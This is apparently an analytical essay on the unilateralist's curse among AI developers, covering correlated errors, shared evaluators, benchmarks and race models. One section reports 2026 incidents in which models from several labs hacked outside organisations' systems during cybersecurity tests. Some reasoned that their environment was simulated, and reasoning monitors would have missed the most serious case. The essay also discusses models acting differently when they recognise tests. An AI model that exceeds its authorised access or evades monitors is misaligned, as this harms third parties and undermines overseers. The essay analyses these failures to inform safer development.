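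### Juries whose votes are correlated

Political theorists reached similar conclusions about voting. In its classic form, Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that jurors vote independently and that each is right more often than wrong. Under these assumptions, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right.

*Information Pooling Through Majority-Rule Voting* (Ladha 1991) extended the Condorcet jury theorem to correlated votes. In a note to their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues cite Ladha's 1992 article for the point that some correlation between voters does not make a majority vote less accurate. *Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Peleg and Zamir 2008) covered correlated votes and jurors of unequal ability.

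*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) explains that the average correlation between votes must not become too large as a jury grows, because additional voters who vote the same way as everyone else contribute little. In the shared-error model, the average correlation stays at ρ however many developers join, so pooling stops improving at 7.9% in the example above.

Correlation can also do more harm in small groups than in large ones. Kaniovski (2008) proved that, in one model of juries with equally able members, positive correlation makes the jury less reliable, and adding members can make it less reliable until it reaches a certain size. Under another set of assumptions, he found that correlation has no effect.

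Results can differ this much because a majority vote depends on how the whole group splits, which the correlation between pairs of voters does not fully determine. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example with three advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right in 50% of cases, exactly two in 30%, and none in 20%. The correlation between advisers is about 0.52, yet the majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78.4% it would achieve if they were independent. This happens because the advisers never split with two wrong and one right, so the majority is wrong only when all three are.

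Such cases suggest that the effect of pooling can't be inferred from a single correlation coefficient. The calculations for developers rest on the stronger assumption that one normally distributed shared error causes all the correlation. If developers instead copy one influential company or evaluator, the pattern might be different. Jury theorists call such a figure an opinion leader. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates the leader's influence on voters into standard measures of correlation, so that results for one kind of model can carry over to the other.

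### Shared bias is a different problem

A shared error is as likely to make a step look worse as better, whereas a shared bias shifts estimates in the same direction every time. If developers tend to be optimistic about their own safeguards, for example, they will overestimate the value of a step on average, and these errors won't balance out over many decisions.

Suppose every estimate is 0.5 too high on average. A step with V\* = −1 then looks to the typical developer like one with V\* = −0.5. The chance that at least one of five independent developers takes it rises from 58% to 84%, while the chance that a single developer takes it rises from 16% to 31%.

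In another note to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues call the effect of optimism "unrelated to the curse", because it would mislead even an actor with no rivals. This makes sense as a definition, but someone judging a real decision wants to know how likely the harmful step is, which depends on both the curse and the bias. The two also reinforce each other, as the same optimism raises the risk by 15 percentage points with one developer and by 26 with five.

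Ignoring bias is particularly misleading once the model includes correlation. With ρ = 0.5 and no bias, the chance of a harmful step is 41%, well below the simple model's figure. Adding a bias of 0.5 raises the chance to 65%, which is above that figure. A bias of about 0.35 cancels the entire reduction in risk from correlation.

Pooling doesn't remove a shared bias either. Bostrom and colleagues say that a majority vote tends to reduce the group's bias if individual biases are at least partly independent, which a shared bias by definition is not. If five developers share a bias of 0.5 and their errors are otherwise independent, their pooled estimate leads to the harmful step 13% of the time, compared with 1.3% without the bias. A larger pool would lower this rate, but only because the bias is smaller than the harm. If the step's true value were −0.4, the estimates would be positive on average,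 and a larger pool would be more likely to go ahead.

Developers can correct for a bias if they know its size. If their estimates are 0.5 too high, they can raise their threshold by 0.5, which returns the chance of a harmful step to what it would be without the bias. They can't correct for a shared error this way because they don't know its direction.

If all developers overestimate the value of a release by 0.5, it is hard to tell from that decision alone whether they have a lasting bias or a shared error that happened to be favourable this time. A record of many past decisions would help, since a bias would tend to push estimates in the same direction each time. But if developers use the same flawed test for years, the resulting error can persist across releases and will look like a bias in the record too.

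### What agreement is worth

The most common mistake is probably to treat agreement among developers as confirmation. Suppose harmful steps with V\* = −1 and beneficial ones with V\* = +1 are equally common, and five unbiased developers all judge a step beneficial. If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are about 4,200 to 1. With correlated errors, the odds fall to 39 to 1 at ρ = 0.5 and 13 to 1 at ρ = 0.8. One developer's favourable judgment alone gives odds of 5 to 1. The same reduction applies if all five judge the step harmful, so correlated errors also weaken the evidence from a unanimous refusal.

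Sasahara and colleagues simulated a panel of fourteen advisers, each right 70% of the time, using the same split into shared and private parts. They found that false unanimity quickly becomes more common as correlation rises. If the advisers were independent, all fourteen would be wrong about once in twenty million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 this happened about once in 2,000 questions, and with 0.5 about once in 66. Someone who sees only the votes cannot tell whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong.

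Sasahara and colleagues also cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as if they were independent. Companies and regulators may well do the same when several developers report that a type of model is safe to release. If those developers all relied on the same outside test, their reports are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

A comment under *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, another LessWrong post, makes the point with an imaginary religion. Ninety per cent of a population belongs to it and takes its view on some question from the same guru. The other ten per cent follow many teachers, who all think the guru is wrong. A simple vote would favour the guru, even though the majority contributes only one independent opinion and the minority several. The commenter adds the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to look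 for forecasters who don't usually agree with one another, and to become more confident when they do.

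## Measuring how much error AI developers share

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of ρ, the correlation between AI developers' errors. The closest studies measure how often separately written programs fail together, or how often different companies' AI models give the same wrong answer.

Measuring ρ directly would require each developer's private estimate of V\* for many past steps, as well as V\* itself, which nobody learns for certain even afterwards. The estimates alone aren't enough because ρ concerns how much error the developers share, and five developers who all approve of a harmless release may agree because they are right. Researchers therefore have to infer ρ from how separate teams in other fields fail and from what the developers have in common.

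### Do separate teams fail separately?

Software engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and choosing each output by a vote among the versions. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently, because two of them will then rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a trusted reference program.

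Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed at once, probably because some parts of the problem are hard for everyone. The students gave similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts had given them the most trouble. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

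Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Much of the overlap came from one geometrical mistake. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

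Using a different tool reduced shared errors only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of same-tool pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools. However, none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's tool failed at all.

Ron and colleagues also grouped the programs in threes and took the majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. One very poor program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and the other two programs in its trio usually outvoted it. But the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, because a majority of their members made the same mistake. Voting removed much of the private error but left the shared error, as the formula for the pooled estimate predicts.

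These experiments make ρ = 0 a poor starting assumption for developers, but they don't show what value to use instead. Researchers could count the programs' failures because each output was right or wrong and failures were frequent enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence where failures have to be extremely rare. The same difficulty applies to a developer's worst misjudgments, so a short record without joint disasters is weak evidence that developers err independently.

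### What the developers have in common

People bring their assumptions with them when they change employers, as some OpenAI staff may have done when they moved to Anthropic. Such moves can spread an error, but they can also make companies' views diverge, because a person who leaves over a disagreement takes the dissenting opinion along. Counting moves between companies would therefore do little to help us estimate ρ unless we also knew why people moved.

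Developers also read the same research and train their models in similar ways, so a weakness in a popular technique can affect all of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) is an exploratory analysis of whether a sample of techniques for making AI systems behave as intended would fail under the same conditions. It recommends that researchers prefer techniques whose failures are uncorrelated with those of the leading ones. Following this recommendation would also lower ρ if different developers adopted different techniques.

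Safety frameworks are another source of shared error. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish one that names dangerous capabilities in advance and ties safeguards to them. If a danger is missing from all the frameworks, every developer can follow its own perfectly and still overlook that danger.

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, can mislead all developers at once. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, was for a time the usual measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems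 raise them, so a developer that relied on the score couldn't easily tell whether it was too high or too low.

A test can also run out of difficult tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) calls values above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Every developer that used these tasks to track its progress lost the same information at about the same time.

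### One contractor, four companies

The clearest case of a shared error in 2026 came from an outside evaluator. Models from several companies gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) traces cases at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI to tests with Irregular, a start-up that evaluates frontier models. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds Google to the list.

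Anthropic's cases did involve Irregular. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents in which a misconfiguration left the test machines connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models they had no connection. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the mistake. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a test that Irregular had also built.

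*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular regards the cases at the four companies as one issue. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise treats Anthropic's four incidents as a problem in the supply of evaluations rather than four independent failures. OpenAI's better-known incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was different. Anthropic points out that the models in that incident broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw.

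In the model's terms, the step was running a test with the usual safeguards switched off. Each developer thought this was acceptable because it believed the test environment was sealed. If four developers each took a harmful step 16% of the time and erred independently, all four would take it in only about one case in 1,600. These developers shared a contractor, so one mistake was enough to lead them all to take the step.

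Anthropic began searching its records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so a rival's openness helped to expose the error. A shared error needn't last if one developer's discovery prompts the others to check, but they have to search the right records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the set that contained the fourth incident.

### Tests that models recognise as tests

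All the leading developers judge their models partly by how the models behave in artificial situations. A model that recognises such a test may behave differently than it would in real use, and then every developer that relies on these tests shares the problem.

The resulting error could make the results too favourable or too harsh. People usually worry about the first, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. The second is also possible. When Anthropic replayed the most serious of its incidents in simulation, two newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and they might be more careful in a real environment. Anthropic is cautious about how far the replay generalises, and acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

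If nobody knows which way the tests err, the result is a shared error and not a shared bias.

### AI models as advisers and graders

Developers increasingly use AI models to do their checking. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents to 481 million records, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. If different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes, this practice adds to the companies' shared error.

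*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. It measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, because two accurate models will agree on many questions by being right. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

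At least on Helm, agreement between models depended more on high accuracy than on having the same developer. Two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise comparable models from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The best models of rival companies may therefore share more errors than the averages suggest.

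The 60% figure is not a value of ρ. Some questions have one tempting wrong answer that a person might also choose, and answering exam questions with known answers is very different from judging whether a release will do harm.

Taking the majority answer from several models mainly protects against relying on a bad one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly 98.4% of the time, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer in 87% of cases. The gains from voting that Ron and colleagues found are consistent with this result because they compared trios with the average program. No vote could have beaten their best programs, since 27 of the 48 never failed. A company should use the best model if it knows which one that is,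 but may still gain from a vote if it doesn't.

### Correlated forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examines judgments closer to the kind that developers make. Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model stated a probability, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between the errors of each pair of models averaged 0.77.

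The 0.77 correlation is a poor estimate of ρ because the calculation inflates it. The same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts, so the errors are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. For example, if half of all events happen and two forecasters state unrelated random probabilities with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their errors will have a correlation of 0.8. Spiro contrasts his result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the earlier researchers calculated errors in the same way.

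The estimate is also limited because the models are old, received a single prompt, and answered questions whose outcomes may have been in their training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks and found a correlation of 0.78 without them. Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.77 would make three models equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, slightly fewer than the 1.3 he gives.

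The average errors are more informative because the subtraction doesn't distort them. The three models come from different companies but share a bias: on average, each overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points.

### When a company's own models rate its risks

Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. The judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrates more accurate models, because it marks their correct answers wrong on questions it gets wrong itself. A developer that uses its current model to grade a stronger successor could therefore underestimate the successor's abilities. If those abilities are dangerous, the release would look safer than it is.

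Models that check behaviour can fail for a similar reason. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of recklessness. The monitors would have missed the most serious incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody could be harmed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the general problem in software security. If similar models write a program, review it and then attack it as a test, a flaw in their shared blind spot passes all three stages.

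Advice from AI models can still reduce the risk of a harmful step. Suppose the staff of five developers make errors with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.2, and each developer averages its staff's estimate with that of an equally accurate AI model. The models' errors have a correlation of 0.8 with one another and none with the staff's. Averaging raises the developers' ρ from 0.2 to 0.5 but lowers σ from 1 to 0.71, and the chance that at least one developer takes a step with V\* = −1 falls from 51% to 24%.

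The gain depends on the models making different mistakes from the staff. Spiro gives some reason to doubt that they do. Across five topics, the models' biases closely resembled those of human forecasters from before the release of ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87. With so few topics, the result could be chance, but the models learned from what people wrote, so they probably picked up some of our mistakes. If a model only repeats the staff's error, the average is no better than the staff's estimate, and the company may become more confident for no good reason.

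### A common direction of error

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Private errors would mostly cancel in a median, so an underestimate like this suggests that many experts share a bias.

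The effect on V\* is less clear. Someone who underestimates the next model may underestimate its benefits as well as its dangers, and the experts on the panel don't decide on releases. Spiro's human forecasters also erred in the opposite direction before ChatGPT, overestimating the chance of "yes" on technology questions by 25 percentage points, though he had only 16 such questions.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers face the same organisational pressures that preceded the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. An organisation can complete all its safety procedures and still drift towards disaster. If every developer drifts in this way, every estimate of V\* is too high, which makes all of them more likely to go ahead. But three disasters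 chosen because they happened can't show how often organisations under similar pressure avoid one. The argument makes shared optimism plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

### Evidence that developers think differently

AI experts disagree a great deal. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, hold opposite views on whether AI threatens humanity. But this disagreement doesn't show that developers err independently, because the people who choose to build frontier systems may come mostly from one side.

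Opposed camps don't imply a low ρ either. Suppose five developers form camps of three and two, with an error correlation of 0.8 inside each camp and none between the camps. The chance that at least one of them takes a step with a true value of V\* = −1 is 42%, almost the same as if ρ were 0.5 for every pair.

The public disagreement over the pace of AI development is weaker evidence about shared error than it seems. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advised AI companies to run as fast as they could and pause if a product seemed unsafe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were more sceptical. But Nvidia mainly supplies chips to the frontier developers and doesn't decide on their releases, while Amodei and Altman, who head two leading developers, took the same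 side. Leaders may also argue for what suits their companies, so their policy positions are only indirect evidence of their estimates of V\*.

Companies' reactions to the Irregular incidents are better evidence of private judgment. Google told journalists that it didn't consider its case misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, because its model had stopped when it realised the systems were real. Anthropic at first described its own cases as closer to an operational failure, but after a longer investigation it concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The two companies reached different conclusions about incidents involving the same contractor's mistake, though both may be right because their models had behaved differently.

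AI models that make similar mistakes on exam questions can still make different choices. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had models play companies in an AI race, choosing in each round between slow, safe development and faster, riskier development. The seven model versions they tested shared no common strategy. Even models that chose the risky option about equally often responded differently to their opponents and to falling behind. Pham and colleagues call the findings exploratory. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the game, so part of the variety may be due to confusion. Differences caused by confusion do lower ρ, but they are little reason for reassurance.

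### Judging ρ for a particular step

Developers may share nearly all their evidence on one question and little on another, so a single ρ for all decisions would be misleading. A ρ of 0.8 seems a reasonable guess when their estimates depend on one evaluator's results, while 0.2 may be closer when the main question is how governments or rivals will react. Most releases involve both kinds of question, so 0.5 is a sensible starting point for them. These values are judgments informed by the evidence above, and nobody has measured them.

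With five developers and V\* = −1, choosing a level that is off by one step changes the chance of harm by about ten percentage points, considerably less than doubling σ did in the simple model. This error matters more when someone cites the developers' agreement as evidence, because agreement is much weaker evidence when ρ is high.

The checklist below helps to choose a level. If the answers point to different levels, the first question should count most, since a flaw in the main evidence can mislead developers who differ in everything else. None of these levels includes a shared bias, so that needs a separate estimate.

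| Question about the step | Low (about 0.2) | Middling (about 0.5) | High (about 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the main evidence come from? | Each developer designed and ran its own tests | Own tests and common benchmarks | One evaluator, contractor or benchmark |
| Who checked the results? | Different outside reviewers with access to the raw records | Staff with help from AI models | Mostly AI models, with few human checks |
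| What is the crux? | How rivals, users or governments will react | Whether the safeguards will withstand attack | How the model will behave outside tests it may recognise |
| When did the developers form their views? | Before they knew the others' views | After some public debate | After a rival had taken a similar step |
| What reasons do they give? | Different reasons based on different evidence | Some reasons in common | The same reasons, traceable to one source |
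| How have they judged similar steps before? | They often disagreed, and their mistakes differed | They made some of the same mistakes | They missed the same problem together |

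## When the choice is how fast and how far to scale

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continued, dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

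In the simple model, a developer either takes a step or refrains from it. But a developer that scales up its models chooses how much compute to use, how fast to add more, how much to spend on safety and how many people get access, and it can revise each choice many times a year. This makes it hard to say whether Anthropic took the step or refrained from it. Developers mostly agree that some scaling is good but disagree about how much.

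### The highest estimate sets the frontier

Suppose there is a best level of scaling, L\*, beyond which the added risk outweighs the added benefit. Each developer estimates L\* with some error and scales up to its estimate. The error spread σ now measures how far a typical developer ends up from L\*. The frontier is the highest level any developer reaches, so the developer with the most favourable estimate sets it, as in the simple model.

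Suppose also that the loss grows with the square of the distance from L\*, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. The table gives illustrative results for independent, normally distributed errors.

| Number of developers | Average overshoot | Chance that the frontier passes L\* | Expected loss (one developer = 1) | Expected loss if they scale to the pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
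| 2 | 0.56σ | 75% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 88% | 1.3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 97% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 99.9% | 2.7 | 0.1 |

The expected squared loss is the square of the average overshoot plus the variance of the highest error. For five developers, that is 1.35 + 0.45 = 1.8. With this loss, the curse increases the expected loss only when there are at least three developers. With two, the higher estimate is too high on average but varies less than a single estimate, and the two effects cancel exactly.

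Shared errors reduce the loss for five developers to 1.8 − 0.8ρ, which is 1.4 at ρ = 0.5. But at that correlation, the loss when developers scale to the pooled estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so correlation again weakens pooling more than it weakens the curse.

If all five developers scaled to 1.16σ below their own estimates, the average overshoot would disappear and the expected loss would fall to 0.45, less than half that of one developer deciding alone. They would need to know N and σ and trust one another to make the same correction, as with the higher threshold in the simple model. If one developer picked at random stops scaling, the average overshoot falls only from 1.16σ to 1.03σ, because that developer usually wasn't setting the frontier. If the developer with the highest estimate stops, the overshoot falls to 0.50σ, because the second-highest estimate then sets the frontier.

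Anthropic had the highest-scoring models in late 2026, so its restraint mattered more than any other developer's. But its delay can hold back the frontier only until a rival reaches the level Anthropic would have reached.

Frequent revision doesn't necessarily correct the overshoot either. If five developers each make four independent estimates during a year and none scales back, the frontier depends on the highest of twenty estimates, which is 1.87σ too high on average. Successive estimates by the same people are probably far from independent, so the real effect would be smaller. Revision helps if the developers learn something between estimates.

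### Too much of a good thing

The curse doesn't affect beneficial steps in the yes-or-no model, because at least one of the independent developers will almost always take each one. But in the continuous model, the frontier overshoots by 1.16σ no matter how beneficial the early scaling is.

When scaling is clearly worthwhile and the best level lies 3σ above the present one, five developers acting separately still obtain 80% of the possible benefit on average, losing the rest by scaling too far. A single developer would obtain 89%, and a joint decision based on the pooled estimate would obtain 98%.

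If the best level is only 1σ above the present one, the five developers overshoot so far that the world ends up worse off, on average, than if nobody had scaled. The net loss is about 80% of what perfect judgment would have gained. They break even when the best level is 1.34σ above the present one. Answering the curse therefore requires showing that the best level is far above the present one relative to the size of the developers' errors, not just that further scaling would be good.

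### A danger point at an unknown level

A squared loss is smooth, so scaling slightly too far does almost no harm. With real AI systems, the harm may jump suddenly, because a model might become able to do something disastrous, such as copying itself out of its developer's control, at a particular level that nobody knows beforehand.

Suppose such a danger point lies 2σ above L\* and each developer, unaware of it, scales to its own estimate of L\*. One developer crosses the danger point 2.3% of the time, at least one of two 4.5% of the time, and at least one of five 10.9% of the time. If the loss from crossing it is a hundred times that of a typical miss, the expected loss rises from 3.3 with one developer to 5.5 with two and 12.7 with five. The expected loss with five developers is now almost four times that with one, instead of 1.8 times, and even a second developer raises it.

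Developers who suspect a danger point can stop short of it. If each estimates where it lies and stays a margin m below that estimate, the chance that at least one crosses it is

P = 1 − Φ(m/σ)^N

This is the simple model's formula with the safety margin in place of the harm. To keep the risk at 1%, a lone developer needs a margin of 2.33σ, while five independent developers each need 2.88σ. Correlation between their errors hardly reduces this, to about 2.8σ at ρ = 0.5. The curse therefore raises the required margin by only about a quarter, which seems a small increase. Underestimating σ is the greater danger. If the errors of five independent developers are twice as large as they believe, the margin meant to keep the risk at 1% leaves it at 32%.

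### Weitzman's free driver

The closest existing theory comes from climate economics. Weitzman's *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015) considers a sunshade of reflective particles in the stratosphere, which he estimated would cost very roughly eight billion dollars a year. This is far cheaper than cutting emissions, and a determined country with a medium-sized economy could pay for it alone. Weitzman calls such a country a "free driver". It produces too much of the good, unlike the free riders economists usually worry about, who leave others to pay for a public good so that the world gets too little of it.

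Each nation in his model has a preferred level of cooling and can add particles at no cost to itself. Its loss is proportional to the gap between the actual level and its preferred one, and too much cooling may hurt more per unit than too little. Removing particles is difficult, so a nation that wants less cooling can't undo what another has done. The outcome is the highest level that any nation prefers, so every other nation gets more cooling than it wants.

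Weitzman proposes a vote with different thresholds for raising and lowering the level of cooling. If too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, raising the level should take three quarters of the votes and lowering it only a quarter. He proves that under his assumptions this rule selects the level that minimises the total loss. With five equal nations, that is the second-lowest preferred level, since four votes are needed to go higher and only three nations want to. He calls the proposal naive because countries have seldom accepted binding international votes, and says the result depends on every nation having the same simple loss function.

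The curse is somewhat worse under losses weighted three to one than under squared losses. Five developers with independent errors have an expected loss 2.2 times that of one developer under the weighted losses, compared with 1.8 times under squared losses.

Weitzman's theory differs from the curse because its nations want different things, and the nation that wants the most cooling gets its way and is happy with the result. In the curse, all the developers want the same thing, and the one that scales furthest would regret it if it knew the true L\*. Nations with different interests have to bargain, and new evidence may not bring them closer to agreement. Developers who differ only in their estimates can share evidence, which makes a vote a second-best solution. With the same three-to-one weights, five developers who pooled their estimates should stop 0.30σ below the average. Weitzman's vote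 would stop them about 0.50σ below it, which is more cautious than necessary.

Real developers probably differ in both ways. A country can pay for a sunshade out of its ordinary budget, but frontier training is so expensive that the richest developer may set the level of scaling, even if a poorer one wants to go further. The free-driver model fits better once several developers have already paid for chips and staff and are deciding how intensively to use them.

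### A race against a rising safety threshold

Weitzman's nations choose a level once, whereas developers choose speeds and watch each other, and the safe level may rise as safety research advances. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this as a game between two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between zero and one, whatever the firms do.

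D is the distance of the frontier above the threshold. The hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens at any moment, is

λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0

λ₀, which may be zero, is the sudden jump in danger at the threshold, and φ(D) is the additional danger, which never falls as D grows and never rises at an increasing rate. The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities, so a careful firm faces the danger that its rival creates. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

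Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to stop and wait for it. If the firms are level at the threshold, both advance at speed g. If they are level above it, they pause until safety catches up, provided safety isn't too far behind. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by departing from it.

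Which of the patterns is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, λeff. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as profitable as it is under the actual hazard.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing |
| Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1−g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

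The cutoffs come from comparing the hazard with the profit from going faster. Racing adds 1−g more capability per unit of time than pacing. If both firms race, their profits grow by α−β for each extra unit of capability. If that growth exceeds the hazard, racing is better than pacing even for the two firms jointly. A firm whose rival always races gains the full α for each extra unit of its own capability, so only a greater hazard would make it slow down alone.

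In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Under their formulas, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and permanent racing is worth 0.345, so both firms would be 16% better off pacing. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing, and then resumes racing once the rival has caught up, gets 0.340. This is slightly less than it would get by racing throughout, so both firms can keep racing even though both would prefer to pace.

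Faster safety research, a greater hazard and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. But if the hazard rises in proportion to D, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance. Even when pacing is an equilibrium, it doesn't guarantee a safe outcome from every starting point. If the threshold is far enough behind, the leader would lose so much by waiting that it races forever.

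The threat that any departure would start a permanent race can also keep firms pacing. If the hazard never exceeds (1−g)α, two firms that start level at the threshold can sustain permanent pacing if and only if it is at least as profitable as racing.

These results don't depend on the unilateralist's curse. The firms know each other's capabilities, where the safety threshold lies and the hazard, so nobody makes a mistake, and they race because racing is profitable. In an extension, firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that there are only two firms, that development has no direct cost and that the firms care about a disaster only because they would lose profits. They note that pacing would be easier if firms cared about the harm to society.

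### Adding the missing errors

If firms can misjudge the hazard, the curse returns as a threat to cooperation, because one firm that mistakenly decides to race is enough to end the pacing. Suppose that in the example above, each firm's estimate of the effective hazard has a standard deviation of 0.3 around the true value of 0.9. A firm whose estimate falls below 0.5 concludes that it would earn more by racing than by pacing, whatever its rival does. Each firm has a 9% chance of making that mistake, and if their errors are independent, there is a 17% chance that at least one of the two does.

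Firms can also misjudge where the threshold is. Suppose that several firms all intend to stop at the safety threshold, that the hazard rises in proportion to D, and that everyone pauses once the mistake becomes clear. If the frontier is a distance d too high, safety takes a time d/g to catch up, and the hazard falls steadily to zero as it does. The accumulated danger is therefore proportional to d squared, which gives a physical basis for the squared loss in the first calculation. Here, though, stopping too low carries no danger. Counting only the overshoots, two independent firms accumulate 1.8 times as much danger as one, and five accumulate 3.6 times as much.

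The danger in this calculation continues during the pause, because it comes from having systems of a given capability rather than from building them. Fudenberg and Koh call this state risk, a term they take from the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Step risk is the danger of advancing to a stronger system, as when a developer first trains a model whose behaviour nobody can predict.

Scaling more slowly reduces state risk by keeping the frontier closer to the safety threshold. It reduces total step risk only if developers use the extra time to make each step safer; otherwise, it postpones the same risk. Stopping completely ends step risk at once, but state risk continues until safety catches up or somebody withdraws the systems.

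Amodei (2026) can appeal to either mechanism in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay in which he first called for a slowdown. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. He thinks the extra time would have been nearly useless in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. On this view, the value of slowing down depends on what researchers can learn from the available models, so the best speed changes as models become more capable.

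### Highest, total or least careful

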